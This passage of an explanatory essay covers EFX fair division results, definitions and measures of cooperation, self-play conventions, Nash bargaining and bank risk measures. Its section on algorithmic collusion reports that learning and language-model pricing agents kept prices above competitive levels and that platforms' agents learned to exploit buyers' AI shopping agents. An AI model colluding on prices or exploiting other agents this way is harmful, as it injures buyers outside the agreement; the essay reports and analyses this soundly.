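Two people can always reach an EFX allocation by a version of cutting and choosing: one divides the items into two shares, either of which they could hold without violating EFX, and the other chooses. Plaut and Roughgarden (2020) proved the first general results of this kind in *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations*. Chaudhury, Garg and Mehlhorn then gave a method for three people with additive values in *EFX Exists for Three Agents*.

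In April 2026, *A Counterexample to EFX* (Akrami, Mayorov and colleagues) showed that an EFX division does not always exist under general values, where the only requirement is that a set is worth more than any smaller set inside it. The researchers used a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a long logical formula true. Three people can divide eight items in only 6,561 ways, but the number of possible preferences over sets of items is enormous. The researchers therefore used each variable in the formula to record whether a person prefers one set to another. They wrote the formula to be true when the preferences are consistent and every division breaks EFX. After about 20 hours, the solver found such preferences. It also proved that none exist for seven items, and a separate program checked the proof, which was about 30 gigabytes.

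That counterexample consists of three long rankings of sets, and it is hard to see from them why EFX fails. *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) soon gave one that a person can check by hand. It also has three people and eight items, but the people's preferences are identical except for how the items are labeled. The values are submodular, so EFX can fail even for people with fairly ordinary preferences.

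In June 2026, He and Tao's *EFX for Additive Chores* settled the question for chores, which are items people would rather not have, such as cleaning duties. For every number of people from four upwards, there are cases with no EFX division, even when costs are additive.

| What people divide | EFX is always possible for | EFX can fail for |
|---|---|---|
| Goods, additive values | Two or three people; four people with up to nine items; any number of people with at most three different sets of values | No case known |
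| Goods, general values | Two people; three people with up to seven items | Three people with eight items |
| Chores, additive costs | Any number of people with identical costs | Four or more people |

The most familiar case, goods with additive values and four or more people, was still unsolved at the end of November 2026. Epoch AI lists it among unsolved problems in *Existence of EFX Allocations* and treats the result on chores as some evidence that a counterexample exists. Recent positive results cover special cases. On 30 November, *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to more kinds of preferences among three people, using a proof found with the help of AI.

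Mathematicians have also proved guarantees weaker than full EFX. Prakash HV (2026), in *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time*, used GPT-6.2 Astra to develop a proof that any number of people with additive values can divide any goods so that each person values their own share at no less than 64.7% of anyone else's share with any one item removed. The previous figure was 61.8%. The sisters' failed split doesn't meet even this weaker standard, because Ella has 6 and Dora has 10 without the clock, a ratio of 60%. With additive values, n people can also always reach an EFX division by setting aside at most n − 2 items, and four heirs never have to set aside more than one.

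EFX can also conflict with Pareto efficiency, a drawback that would remain even if an EFX division always existed. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski, 2026) gives an example with four people and eight items in which no EFX division is Pareto efficient. Every item in this example has some value to everyone, whereas earlier examples relied on items that were worthless to someone.

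| Item | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 | Value to person 3 | Value to person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| y | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| a | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| p | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Items x and y are so valuable that EFX requires each to be somebody's whole share. If such a person also held a small item, the others could ignore the small item and still envy the large one. One EFX division gives x to person 1, y to person 2, c, d and p to person 3, and a, b and q to person 4. They value their own shares at 7, 7, 8 and 6. Persons 2, 3 and 4 could then trade so that person 2 has b, c and q, person 3 has y and p, and person 4 has a and d. The values become 7, 8, 8 and 6, so person 2 gains and nobody loses. But the new division fails EFX, because person 4 values y alone at 7, more than their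 own share, and person 3 holds y along with p. Every other EFX division in this case can also be changed so that someone gains and nobody loses, but the result again fails EFX.

Someone writing software for heirs can therefore guarantee a division that is both EF1 and efficient, but not one that is both EFX and efficient. With four or more heirs, they cannot guarantee even EFX alone. The program can still search for an EFX division for a particular family, and with additive values, nobody has yet found a family for which none exists.

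### Would people accept an EF1 share?

EF1 permits large differences in value. Suppose two brothers inherit a house worth 500, a car worth 20 and a boat worth 20. EF1 allows one to take the house and the car and the other only the boat, because their shares are equal if the house is ignored. EFX would require giving the car to the brother with the boat, who would then have 40 against 500. Few people would feel fairly treated under either standard, and a payment from one brother to the other would help more than a better choice of standard. In larger groups, different people may also have to ignore different items, which together may include every item.

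In *Hide, Not Seek*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2022) tested how people react to such shares. They recruited 360 people online to play pirates dividing treasure. Each participant saw twelve divisions and could keep the share on offer or swap it for another pirate's. One group got EF1 shares. Another group got shares from divisions in which the researchers had hidden up to two items, so that no pirate would envy another's share based on the items they could see. Participants with EF1 shares asked to swap nearly six times as often as those in the hidden-item group.

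This overstates the case against EF1. The researchers deliberately chose EF1 divisions in which people had to ignore many different items. They also paid a bonus for collecting valuable treasure, so participants may have swapped to earn more money rather than because they thought the division was unfair. Participants who would have gained by swapping were much less likely to swap when they could not see all the items, but this may only mean that they did not know they would gain. It does not show that hiding items makes a division fair.

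In a later study, *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) paid 150 people a flat fee of one dollar to judge divisions of ten items among four pirates. Some groups said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they wanted to swap. Participants approved of their shares more often when asked about acceptability than when asked about swapping. Those asked about swapping clearly preferred envy-free shares to EF1 shares. Among those asked about acceptability, this preference was significant in one group but not in another, whose members could also see how the other pirates valued the shares.

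The same experiment tested proportionality and a weaker standard, PROP1, which a share meets if adding one item could make it proportional. Participants accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of shares that met only PROP1. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group of 30 gave only about 60 answers for each kind of share, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

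These results suggest that many people will tolerate a somewhat smaller share, but that they do not mentally remove an item from the other person's share, as EF1 assumes. People usually want a better share when they can see it and are free to take it. The stakes in both experiments were tiny, and no participant had a personal attachment to the items, as someone might to a piano they grew up with.

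People may care more about equal outcomes than about envy, as participants did in bargaining experiments by Herreiner and Puppe. The corresponding standard is equitability, which requires everyone to get the same value from their own share. Unlike envy-freeness, it compares one person's satisfaction with another's, so it needs a common scale. Hosseini, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees* that even the "up to one item" versions of the two standards can conflict. In their example, there are 113 people and 341 items, and each person wants exactly 165 of the items. Both versions can always be met for up to seven people if each person either wants an item or doesn't, and all want the same number of items. A large organisation may have to choose between them.

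How people reach a division also affects how fair they think it is. Lee and Baykal compared divisions from Spliddit, a website that computes fair divisions, with ones that groups had agreed on by discussion. About a third of the time, participants found the computed division less fair. In a later study, Lee and colleagues found that letting people change Spliddit's proposal made it seem fairer, while explaining the proposal did not. Heirs could start from an EF1 division and then trade, although a trade that harms nobody can still create envy, as it did for person 4.

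## Turning cooperation into an objective

Two heirs cooperate when they trade items after a division so that each gets something they like better. Bees cooperate to defend a hive, and robots cooperate to carry a table. Shops that keep their prices up together are also cooperating, from their own point of view. Anyone building a program that cooperates has to decide which of these cases its objective should reward.

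### Three working definitions

The biologists West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition excludes cases like elephant dung, which feeds beetles although the elephant is only getting rid of waste. Two species of bacteria that live on each other's waste aren't cooperating either, unless one has evolved to produce more waste because feeding the other brings it more in return. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, defines a cooperative act quantitatively, as one that costs the actor c and gives someone else a benefit b, where b is larger than c.

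Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and they look for mutual gains, which leave every party better off. A bee that dies stinging an intruder fits the biologists' definition of cooperation, but it doesn't share in any gain. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) counts two agents as cooperating if their joint behaviour is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome they could settle on would be better for both.

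Engineers who build multi-agent systems care about the joint result of several programs or robots acting in the same environment. *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization* (Cuervo and Alzate, 2020) defines cooperation as a property of a coordinated set of actions that improves the system's performance.

If agents all share one reward, as a team of warehouse robots might, that reward can serve as the objective. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that the remaining difficulties are technical, such as working out which robot's action earned the reward. The objective is harder to define when each agent has its own reward.

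### Social dilemmas and the price of anarchy

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if no one cooperates than if everyone does. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the payoff to the player whose choice is in the left-hand column.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
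|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and "sucker's payoff". The usual conditions for a prisoner's dilemma are

T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S.

Under the first condition, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Under the second, players earn more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. If each player can give up c to give the other b, as in the definition with costs and benefits, then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. These payoffs meet both conditions whenever b is larger than c.

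When both players defect, neither can gain by changing their choice alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium, and here it is the only one. It gives the players a total of 2, while mutual cooperation would give them 6. The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, so here it is 6/2 = 3. Self-interested play loses two thirds of the total the players could have had.

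The ratio changes if the same amount is added to every payoff. If each player also received 10 for turning up, it would be 26/22, or about 1.18, though nobody's incentives would change. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, avoids this by using a scale on which 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. On that scale, the outcome in which one player exploits the other scores (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75, with or without the extra 10.

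The scale measures the total regardless of who gets it, so exploitation scores 0.75, which may seem high.

### Rewarding the total, or coordination

Maximising the players' total gives the right answer with the payoffs above, since 6 is more than 5 or 2. But if T were 7, exploitation would total 7 + 0 = 7, so a program that maximised the total would have one player cooperate and the other defect. The second condition for a prisoner's dilemma rules out this case, but real situations don't have to satisfy it. If the players met repeatedly and took turns exploiting each other, each would average 3.5, which is better for both than cooperating every time. But the total would be the same if one player were exploited every time.

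One of Tewolde and colleagues' own test games has a similar feature. In their trust game, the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the returns. If the second player shares, both get 10. If the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. The total is 20 either way, so an objective based on the total gives both outcomes the same score.

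Cuervo and Alzate's index rewards coordination as well as results. It is

ψ = ρ × J,

where J is the performance of the whole system and ρ measures how strongly the agents' actions are correlated. As they point out, the index is zero for independent actions, however successful. Suppose two doctors agree in the morning that each will take one ward, and then treat their patients without consulting each other. If what one does during the day tells an observer nothing about what the other is doing, their score is zero, even if every patient recovers.

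The index can also rank worse behaviour above better. Cuervo and Alzate measure correlation by mutual information, which is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, there is no uncertainty to reduce, so ρ and the index are both 0, even though the players earn the maximum total of 6. If they instead toss a shared coin each round, cooperating on heads and defecting on tails, they earn an average total of only 4. But their actions share one bit of information, so the index is 1 × 4 = 4.

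Correlation can still be useful in training. Cuervo and Alzate gave each agent its usual reward plus a bonus for mutual information, and report that this promoted cooperation in a simulated game about sharing a renewable resource. Such a bonus can push agents to respond to one another, even if it would be a poor way to judge the finished system.

### Agents that cooperate only with their own copies

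Performance alone can mislead too, because it depends on who the partners are. Suppose two robots heading towards each other must both swerve left or both swerve right. Developers often train such agents by self-play, in which copies learn together. Each training run settles on left or right by chance, and the copies from that run never collide, so they would get a perfect score if tested together. But robots from separate runs "crash half the time" when they meet, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) put it in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

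The robots have learned a convention, a choice that works only because others make the same one. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes arbitrary conventions as a frequent result of self-play. Researchers can detect them with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The agents' average score with copies of themselves minus their average score with agents from other runs shows how much they rely on private conventions. For the swerving robots, this difference is 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points.

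*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) proposes a way to train agents that can work with strangers. In its example, two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and get 1 when paired with a copy of themselves. With a separately trained partner, they match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Other-play randomly swaps the labels of equivalent levers during training, so an agent can't rely on a particular one of the nine. It learns to choose the 0.9 lever, the only one it can identify without labels, and gets 0.9 with any partner trained the same way.

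This works when there is a unique best answer that doesn't depend on labels. Treutlein and colleagues show that there can be several, and then separately trained agents may again choose differently. They prove that a shared tie-breaking rule solves the problem as the field had formally defined it. But that rule is another arbitrary convention that the agents have to agree on beforehand. They conclude that the formal problem did not capture what researchers wanted.

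Cross-play usually pairs agents trained with the same person's code, so it can understate how much agents trained with one method differ. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) therefore pairs agents from separately written versions of the same method. The simulated drivers in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), however, came from five separate training runs and did about as well with one another as with their own copies. Perhaps the road layout settles many of the choices that the swerving robots had to make by chance.

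An ideal agent would cooperate with any partner capable of cooperation. Loftin and colleagues explain why this is hard to achieve. A group of agents could begin each encounter with a secret sequence of moves, and act only in their own interest if the partner didn't respond correctly. They would cooperate perfectly with one another but with nobody else. A newcomer can't guess the sequence, so it would have to get cooperation from any partner that simply learns which actions earn it the most reward. Whether one agent can do that is an open question. It is also impossible to test every mixture of partners, because the number of possible groups grows too fast.

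### When cooperation harms someone else

So far, the game has affected only the players. Now suppose the two players are shops, where "cooperate" means charging a high price and "defect" means undercutting the other shop. The payoffs are the same as before, and the values for the benefit to buyers are invented.

| | Shops' total | Buyers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge high prices | 6 | 3 | 9 |
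| Both charge low prices | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The shops face a social dilemma with a price of anarchy of 3, but the "anarchy" is competition, which benefits the buyers. High prices also put off some people who would have bought at the low price, so the total for everyone falls from 10 to 9.

Pricing programs can reach the high-price outcome by themselves. In Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), simulated sellers used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each choice will eventually earn. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one seller cut its price, the others punished it temporarily, then gradually returned to what the paper calls "cooperation". Researchers call such results algorithmic collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*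 (2026) defines the autonomous kind as prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without being designed to collude.

The outcome depends on details that a seller might regard as purely technical, such as the choice of learning program. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues simulated a market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets all the customers, which normally drives prices down to cost. They tested every pairing of seven conventional learning programs. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include a program called UCB ended near the competitive price. When two copies of UCB competed, prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the highest allowed price. Such results support the claim in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025)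 that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

Bichler and colleagues then used language models as sellers. Models that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set one price each round could keep prices high. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and assigned probabilities to a set of prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because it has a specific meaning in competition law.

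Differences between sellers can protect buyers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when one agent is less patient than the other, because the impatient agent is more tempted to undercut now and suffer later. The swerving robots lacked the ability to cooperate well with all kinds of strangers, but in a market that ability could harm buyers by helping agents overcome this obstacle.

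Companies at different levels of a market can also cooperate in harmful ways. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of buyers' AI shopping agents, with no explicit agreement.

Courts now face such cases. The Taiwanese news report *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) describes a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels. The hotels gave private price and occupancy data to the same pricing program, and allegedly followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The guests say room prices rose even as occupancy fell. On 29 July 2026, an American appeals court ruled that their claim of an illegal conspiracy was plausible. It did not decide whether the claim was true, and it accepted that using an algorithm is not anticompetitive in itself.

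An agreement between competitors might sometimes protect outsiders rather than harm them. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" means keeping competitors out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether the law should treat such an agreement as ordinary safety cooperation or as something that needs special protection. The public gains if a slowdown reduces a serious danger, but loses if it mainly shields the companies from new rivals. The companies could gain the same amount in both cases, so measuring how well they cooperate with each other can't show whether the public benefits.

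### Dividing the gains

Even when the parties are known and nobody else is affected, they still have to divide what they gain. Suppose Farid and Greta can earn 100 together. If they fail to agree, Farid will earn 20 alone and Greta will earn nothing. These two amounts are their fallbacks. Any split of the whole 100 that gives Farid at least 20 leaves neither of them worse off than their fallback, and every such split is Pareto efficient. The instruction "cooperate" doesn't determine which of these splits a program should choose, and neither does "maximise the total", since the total is always 100.

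The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If f is Farid's share, the product is

(f − 20) × (100 − f),

which is largest halfway between 20 and 100, at f = 60. Farid gets 60 and Greta 40, so each gains 40 and the product is 1,600. Equal division gives them 50 each, which makes the gains 30 and 50 and the product 1,500.

Nash derived this rule from four axioms. The result must be efficient, treat parties in identical positions alike, not depend on the units in which each party measures satisfaction, and stay the same if options the parties would not have chosen are removed. Only maximizing the product of gains meets all four. This product closely resembles the Nash welfare that protects heirs from envy, except that it measures gains over a fallback.

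Someone may accept the mathematics and still object to its consequences. If Farid could raise his fallback from 20 to 40, the rule would give him 70 instead of 60, so he has a reason to spend up to 10 on improving his alternatives, even if he never uses them and the spending adds nothing to the 100. The fallback may also come from inherited wealth or a threat.

The rule can also be hard on the poor. Suppose the first few units of money matter much more to Greta than later ones, so that her satisfaction is the square root of her share. The product is then (f − 20) × √(100 − f), which is largest at about f = 73. Greta gets 27 instead of 40 because she has more to lose if the talks fail. This may be a fair prediction of how the two would bargain, but it would be an odd recommendation from an arbitrator. Equal division avoids both results by ignoring fallbacks, but it offers Farid less than he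 could reasonably hold out for.

Even with better institutions, someone still has to choose among the good outcomes, and the reasons for choosing one are mostly about fairness. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if an outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the original game, the parties can sustain it as an equilibrium once they can sign enforceable contracts, delegate to a mediator, or expect to meet often enough. But this result applies to many different outcomes, and everyone defecting usually remains an equilibrium too.

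### The Concordia contest

A test of cooperation should use many partners and settings if a single one can mislead. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) sets out a protocol that measures how well an agent finds and achieves mutual gains across varied partners and settings. It uses Concordia, a program in which language-model agents act out situations in ordinary language and another language model, the game master, decides what happens as a result.

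The organisers wrote background characters with different habits, such as naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators, and mixed them with the agent under test in two ways. In "resident" mode, copies of the agent form the majority, which shows whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. In "visitor" mode, the agent is in the minority and has to adapt to the others' habits. The swerving robots would do well among copies of themselves but could fail as visitors.

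There were five kinds of setting.

| Setting | What the agents have to do |
|---|---|
| Pub coordination | Choose the same pub as their friends although they prefer different ones, and some pubs may be closed |
| Haggling | Agree on prices with other merchants |
| Labour action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working |
| State formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders |
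| Reality show | Play a series of small games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with time to talk in between |

The contest ran in late 2024 with 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every team had to use the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that richer teams had no advantage. The teams wrote the code around it, for example to give the agent a memory or make it plan. They practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 that no team had seen. The best few agents also played one another.

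The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five did significantly better than a standard "rational agent" used for comparison. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organisers had labelled the scenarios with these skills before the contest, which makes the pattern more convincing than one found afterwards. The best agents differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion.

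The average is weak evidence of what AI can do now. The model was small and is two years old, and it sometimes produced text that made no sense in the game. Several teams reported much higher scores in practice than in the final test, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios. Fourteen text-only situations are a small sample of social life. The protocol will stay useful longer than the scores, because anyone can rerun it with a newer model.

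The score relies on the organisers' judgement about what counts as cooperation. They divided strategies into cooperative and uncooperative ones in advance, which avoids comparing one person's welfare with another's. They also built the settings so that an agent's own returns would be high only if it cooperated skilfully. In the shops' market, the same kind of score would reward fixing prices. The strike is similar in that workers who stick together raise the price of their labour at the boss's expense. Most people would treat the two cases differently, as American law does, but they would do so because of who the parties are and how much power they have, not because of the payoffs.

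### Language models in groups

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. In one-off games the recent models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Huynh, Pham and colleagues, by contrast, found in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* that models contributed to a common fund even when this could help nobody.

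In the collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p. A player who pays a fair share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so the fund is worth filling only if p is above one half. At a risk of 90%, paying nothing leaves an average of 4 each, so the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best outcome to the worst equilibrium, is 20/4 = 5. But equal contributions that exactly fill the fund are also an equilibrium, so self-interested players could reach the best outcome if each expected the others to pay their share.

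Four of the five models paid about the fair share at every risk above zero. All except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero. Here is each player's average contribution at zero risk, first with the standard instructions and then with neutral wording and a sentence saying that only the player's own cash mattered.

| Model | Standard instructions | Own cash is all that matters |
|---|---|---|
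| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Neutral wording alone made little difference, so the effect came from the sentence about cash. Differences in instructions probably explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies, because Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, while Huynh and colleagues' standard instructions gave the players no goal. A developer who tests whether a model is cooperative may largely be measuring the effect of how the instructions are worded.

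Success rates also hid large differences between models. Gemini groups and Grok groups both filled the fund in every game, but Gemini players kept an average of 20 units and Grok players only 5, because Grok continued contributing after the fund was full. Qwen tended to contribute its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When one Qwen player joined five Gemini players, who never contributed more than necessary, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, although all-Gemini groups had never failed. Groups of Claude players, who contributed slightly more than necessary, could make up for the same partner's shortfall. The study covers one game and five models, mostly cheaper ones that companies might run in large numbers, so other models could well behave differently.

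*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) also finds that in groups that mixed several models, Gemma 3 cooperated between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on how the players were connected.

Tewolde and colleagues found that changing the rules of the game had a larger effect on cooperation than anything about the models' characters. They compared several mechanisms on the scale from 0 for general defection to 1 for general cooperation.

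| Mechanism | How it works | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 0.07 |
| Extended reputation | Partners change, and players see a partner's record and the records of that partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Simple reputation | Partners change, and players see only a partner's own record | 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round | 0.59 |
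| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players may agree on payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 |

Under the theorem, all of these mechanisms except simple reputation can sustain full cooperation, and a weaker version of the theorem covers simple reputation. In practice, more information about reputations made the results worse, and models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned most, the results for repetition, mediation and contracts rose to 0.99 or higher. Without a mechanism, the same switching lowered the result further. Selfish optimisation can therefore support or destroy cooperation, depending on the rules, and a designer who controls the rules may achieve more than one who tries to make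 each agent kinder. But contracts need someone to enforce them, and the parties must be able to compensate each other with something both value.

### Whether cooperation is contested in the way fairness is

Part of the difficulty is that one word covers many things. *Taxonomy of Cooperation and Reciprocity* lists ten kinds of cooperation, from exchange and formal obligation to gifts and philanthropy, and finds many of them barely related. West and colleagues think much of the disagreement in their field comes from using the same term in different senses. A biologist and a robotics engineer who explained their definitions to each other would have little left to disagree about, so this part of the problem is confusion rather than an essentially contested concept.

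A larger part comes from missing information. Nobody can say whether an agent cooperates well without knowing who its partners are, what each party would get without an agreement, and who counts as a party. The robot that always swerves left is a perfect partner or a dangerous one, depending on whom it meets. Farid's offer of 40 to Greta is an even split of the gains if his fallback is 20, but a poor deal for her if it is zero. The shops are cooperating if only shops count as parties. With this information, many questions about cooperation have definite answers that people can calculate or test. Fairness is different, because people could know everything about Anna, Boris and Clara and still disagree about who should get the bed.

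But supplying them sometimes takes moral judgment as well as facts. A developer can mostly settle who the partners are by finding out whom an agent is likely to meet. Whether a fallback should count when it rests on a threat, and whether buyers or the public should have a say in an agreement between companies, depend on what people owe each other. A team of warehouse robots with one owner and one goal raises neither question, and for such a team cooperation is much easier to define than fairness. For Farid and Greta, or for AI companies that want to slow down together, defining good cooperation includes deciding what is fair.

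## Turning risk reduction into an objective

"Reduce risk" is as vague an instruction as "be fair", but bank supervisors from most of the world's large economies have agreed on a formula for one narrow version of it, which sets how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses on its trades. Those losses are all in money, so anyone can add them up, whereas no common unit measures how much each of two sisters wants the same piano. Prices also change daily, so supervisors can regularly compare a bank's forecasts with the results.

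### Three measures and two loans

Suppose a loan has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected, or average, loss is 0.04 × 100 = 4. Minimising expected loss is sensible for someone who makes thousands of small, unrelated loans, but it treats a 4% chance of losing 100 the same as a certain loss of 4.

Value at risk is the loss that the lender will exceed only with a set probability. At the 95% level, it is the smallest number ℓ for which

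P(L > ℓ) ≤ 5%,

where L is the loss. The chance of losing anything on this loan is only 4%, so its value at risk is 0. It would still be 0 if the loan could lose a million.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. These are the 4% of cases in which the borrower defaults and the loss is 100, plus another 1% with no loss, so the average is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80.

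Suppose the lender makes a second loan on the same terms to an unrelated borrower. The probability that both borrowers default is 0.16%, and the probability that exactly one defaults is 7.68%. The chance of some loss is 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so value at risk rises to 100. The worst 5% of cases are the 0.16% with a loss of 200 and another 4.84% with a loss of 100, so expected shortfall is 103.2.

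| | One loan | Sum of two separate figures | Two loans together | One loan of twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 80 | 160 | 103.2 | 160 |

A lender who wanted the lowest value at risk would give all the money to one borrower. Most people would consider that riskier than lending to several, and it also has a higher expected shortfall.

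### Four axioms

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure "coherent" if it has all four. The measure ρ(L) is the amount of capital that would make a position acceptable.

1. Monotonicity: if one position loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk is at least as high.
2. Cash invariance: adding an amount m in cash lowers the risk by m, so ρ(L − m) = ρ(L) − m.
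3. Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk, and in general ρ(kL) = kρ(L) for any k that is not negative.
4. Subadditivity: the risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks, so ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

Value at risk has the first three properties but lacks the fourth. In the example of the two loans, the value at risk is 0 for each loan alone but 100 for both together.

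Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, illustrates the case for subadditivity with an exchange's clearing house, which guarantees its members' trades and takes a cash deposit from each. If two members merge their holdings, one's gains can cover the other's losses, so the clearing house never needs a larger total deposit than before. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, adds that a firm can't use value at risk to divide a risk limit among its activities. With a subadditive measure, a bank can give ten trading desks a limit of 10 each and know that its total risk is at most 100. With value at risk, the bank could exceed 100 even if every desk kept to its limit.

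Expected loss and the largest possible loss satisfy all four axioms, as expected shortfall does. Every coherent measure equals the worst expected loss over some set of probability distributions. For expected loss, the set contains only the lender's own estimate. For expected shortfall at the 95% level, it contains every distribution that comes from assuming that some event with a 5% probability has happened. Someone still has to decide how pessimistic to be, because the axioms don't determine that.

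### How bank supervisors changed measures

The Basel Committee, in which supervisors from more than two dozen countries set common standards for banks, let banks use value at risk to calculate capital for trading losses under rules dating from 1996. That capital proved too small in the 2008 financial crisis. The committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) found that the measure missed "tail risk", meaning rare but very large losses, and gave banks an incentive to take on such risks. A trader whose limit ignores the worst 1% of cases can earn steady fees by insuring others against those cases. The old calculation also relied on recent prices, so banks needed little capital in the calm before a crisis.

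The Committee first proposed expected shortfall in May 2012 and adopted it in January 2016. It set the level at 97.5%, so the measure averages the worst 2.5% of cases. If losses followed a bell curve, the result would be almost the same as value at risk at 99% (2.34 standard deviations instead of 2.33). The two measures differ more when extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies, as they tend to be in markets.

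The main technical objection to expected shortfall is that it depends on very few observations. A year has about 250 trading days, and the worst 2.5% of them is about six. Suppose the six worst losses are 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15, with an average of 12.5. If the largest had been 60, the average would be 20, but a measure based only on the smallest of the six would not have changed. Rau-Bredow cites a 2010 paper by Cont and colleagues that found a general conflict between subadditivity and this kind of stability.

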